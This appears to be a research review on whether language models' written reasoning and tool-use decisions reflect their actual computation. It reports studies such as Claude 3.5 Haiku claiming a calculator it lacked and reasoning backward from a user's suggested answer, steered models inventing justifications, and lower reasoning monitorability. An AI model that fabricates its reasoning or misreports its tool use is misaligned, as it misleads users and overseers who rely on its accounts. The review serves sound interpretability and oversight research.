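Kudo and colleagues found that models work out answers to problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" while writing the steps. Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything, a probe could read the value of B, the easier of the two, from the model's activations about half the time. But changing those activations had almost no effect on the value of B the model later wrote. Each number it wrote depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the necessary information. The researchers conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation, at least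 for these toy problems.

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) seems to find the opposite in three smaller models. Liu took GSM8K problems that each model had solved, altered the numbers in the written solution, placed the altered solution in the model's turn and had the model give the final answer. The table shows how often that answer was right. The sets of problems differ slightly between rows.

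| Written solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, correct result | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct intermediate numbers, wrong result | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct intermediate numbers, cut off before the result | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No written solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The models mostly copied the result at the end of the solution and ignored the rest. When they wrote their own solutions, the final answer matched the last number in the steps 96% to 97% of the time.

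The two studies test models at different points in a solution. In Kudo's problems, the text just before the answer is "A = 1 + 5, A =", so the model still has to add. In Liu's, the solution usually contains the answer already, so the model only has to copy it, as a person would. Liu makes no claim about how the models calculated the earlier steps, so a model could still calculate each step as it writes it and then copy the last result.

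The copying matters when the last number is wrong. When the result was removed, Qwen got 39.9% of the problems right, mostly by doing one more operation. When a wrong result replaced it, Qwen usually copied that number instead of doing the operation. Larger models copied wrong results less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time, compared with about 90% for the 1.5B model.

Models can also make up a step. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku problems that required the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. In one response, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation. In another case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backward from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps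 changed to fit it.

On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it always got the root right, whatever the user suggested. In these examples, the steps Claude wrote reflected its actual calculation when it could do the calculation and were made up when it couldn't.

### Needing a tool and calling one

A model that can't calculate a cosine should call a calculator if it has one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small Qwen and Llama models call tools when they need them. Each model first tried every question ten times without a tool. If it failed a question even once, the researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

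Depending on the model, models either called the calculator unnecessarily or failed to call it when they needed it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems. Some of these mismatches are harmless, since an unnecessary call can be a sensible precaution. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of the problems and failed to make a necessary one on only 3.5%. But Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary call on 39.0%.

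A probe trained to predict whether a model needed a tool and another trained to predict whether it would call one both worked reasonably well on arithmetic. But in the last layers, just before the model started its answer, the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions. In Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity on arithmetic was −0.018, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most mismatches between needing a tool and calling one occurred on questions where the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite.

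The paper calls this a gap between knowing and doing, but "knowing" may be too strong, because this probe, like the probes for correctness, may only be detecting hard problems. Long sums with large numbers are easy to recognize as hard. Still, when software used the probe's signal to force or block tool calls on new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

Asking the models whether a tool was necessary was much less useful than probing them. Their yes-or-no answers on arithmetic scored between 0.07 and 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while probes on most of the models scored above 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B answered that no tool was necessary for any of the factual questions.

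Asking the question also changed the behavior it was meant to reveal. After answering, Qwen3-8B made a different decision about the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

### Decisions before the reasoning

Reasoning models often discuss in writing whether to call a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether models reach the decision through this discussion. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict, before the first token of reasoning, whether the model would call a tool. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

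They then steered the models by adding or subtracting the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and activations that didn't. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions when the models reasoned first. Steering in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions.

The model often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Normally, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. On one benchmark, two other models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the reasoning relied on invented facts, values or user intentions.

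This is good evidence that a model's stated reasons can be wrong, but weaker evidence that it decides before it reasons. If none of the available tools fits a request, anyone can predict from the prompt that the model probably won't call one. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the steering could have changed the decision at any point in that process.

The results are compatible with Kudo's. Whether to use a tool may be fairly clear from the prompt, while finding the value of A takes several calculations. The written steps can be essential for the arithmetic even if the model's discussion of whether to use a calculator doesn't change its decision.

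### Evidence that can replace the model's word

The best way to check a claim about tool use is to read the software's log of calls and results. If the log shows that Python returned 859 just before the model answered 859, that is much stronger evidence that the answer came from Python than the model's own account would be. Having the model simulate the same program without running it can then show whether it needed Python.

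Liu reran some of the tests on problems with new numbers and got similar results, which helps rule out memorized GSM8K answers as an explanation for the copying.

Researchers can test whether a model's written steps affect its answer by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes to match. They can also suggest a wrong answer and check whether the steps shift to support it. Neither test requires access to the model's activations. Researchers with that access can also use patching, but the results apply only to the problems tested.

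Reading a model's reasoning can still reveal a wrong method or an invented value, but that reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI reports that monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing, is lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers are also trying to make self-reports more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. A confession could reveal a shortcut even when the final answer looks correct. But researchers still have to compare confessions with logs and experiments to find out how often they are true and how many shortcuts go unreported.
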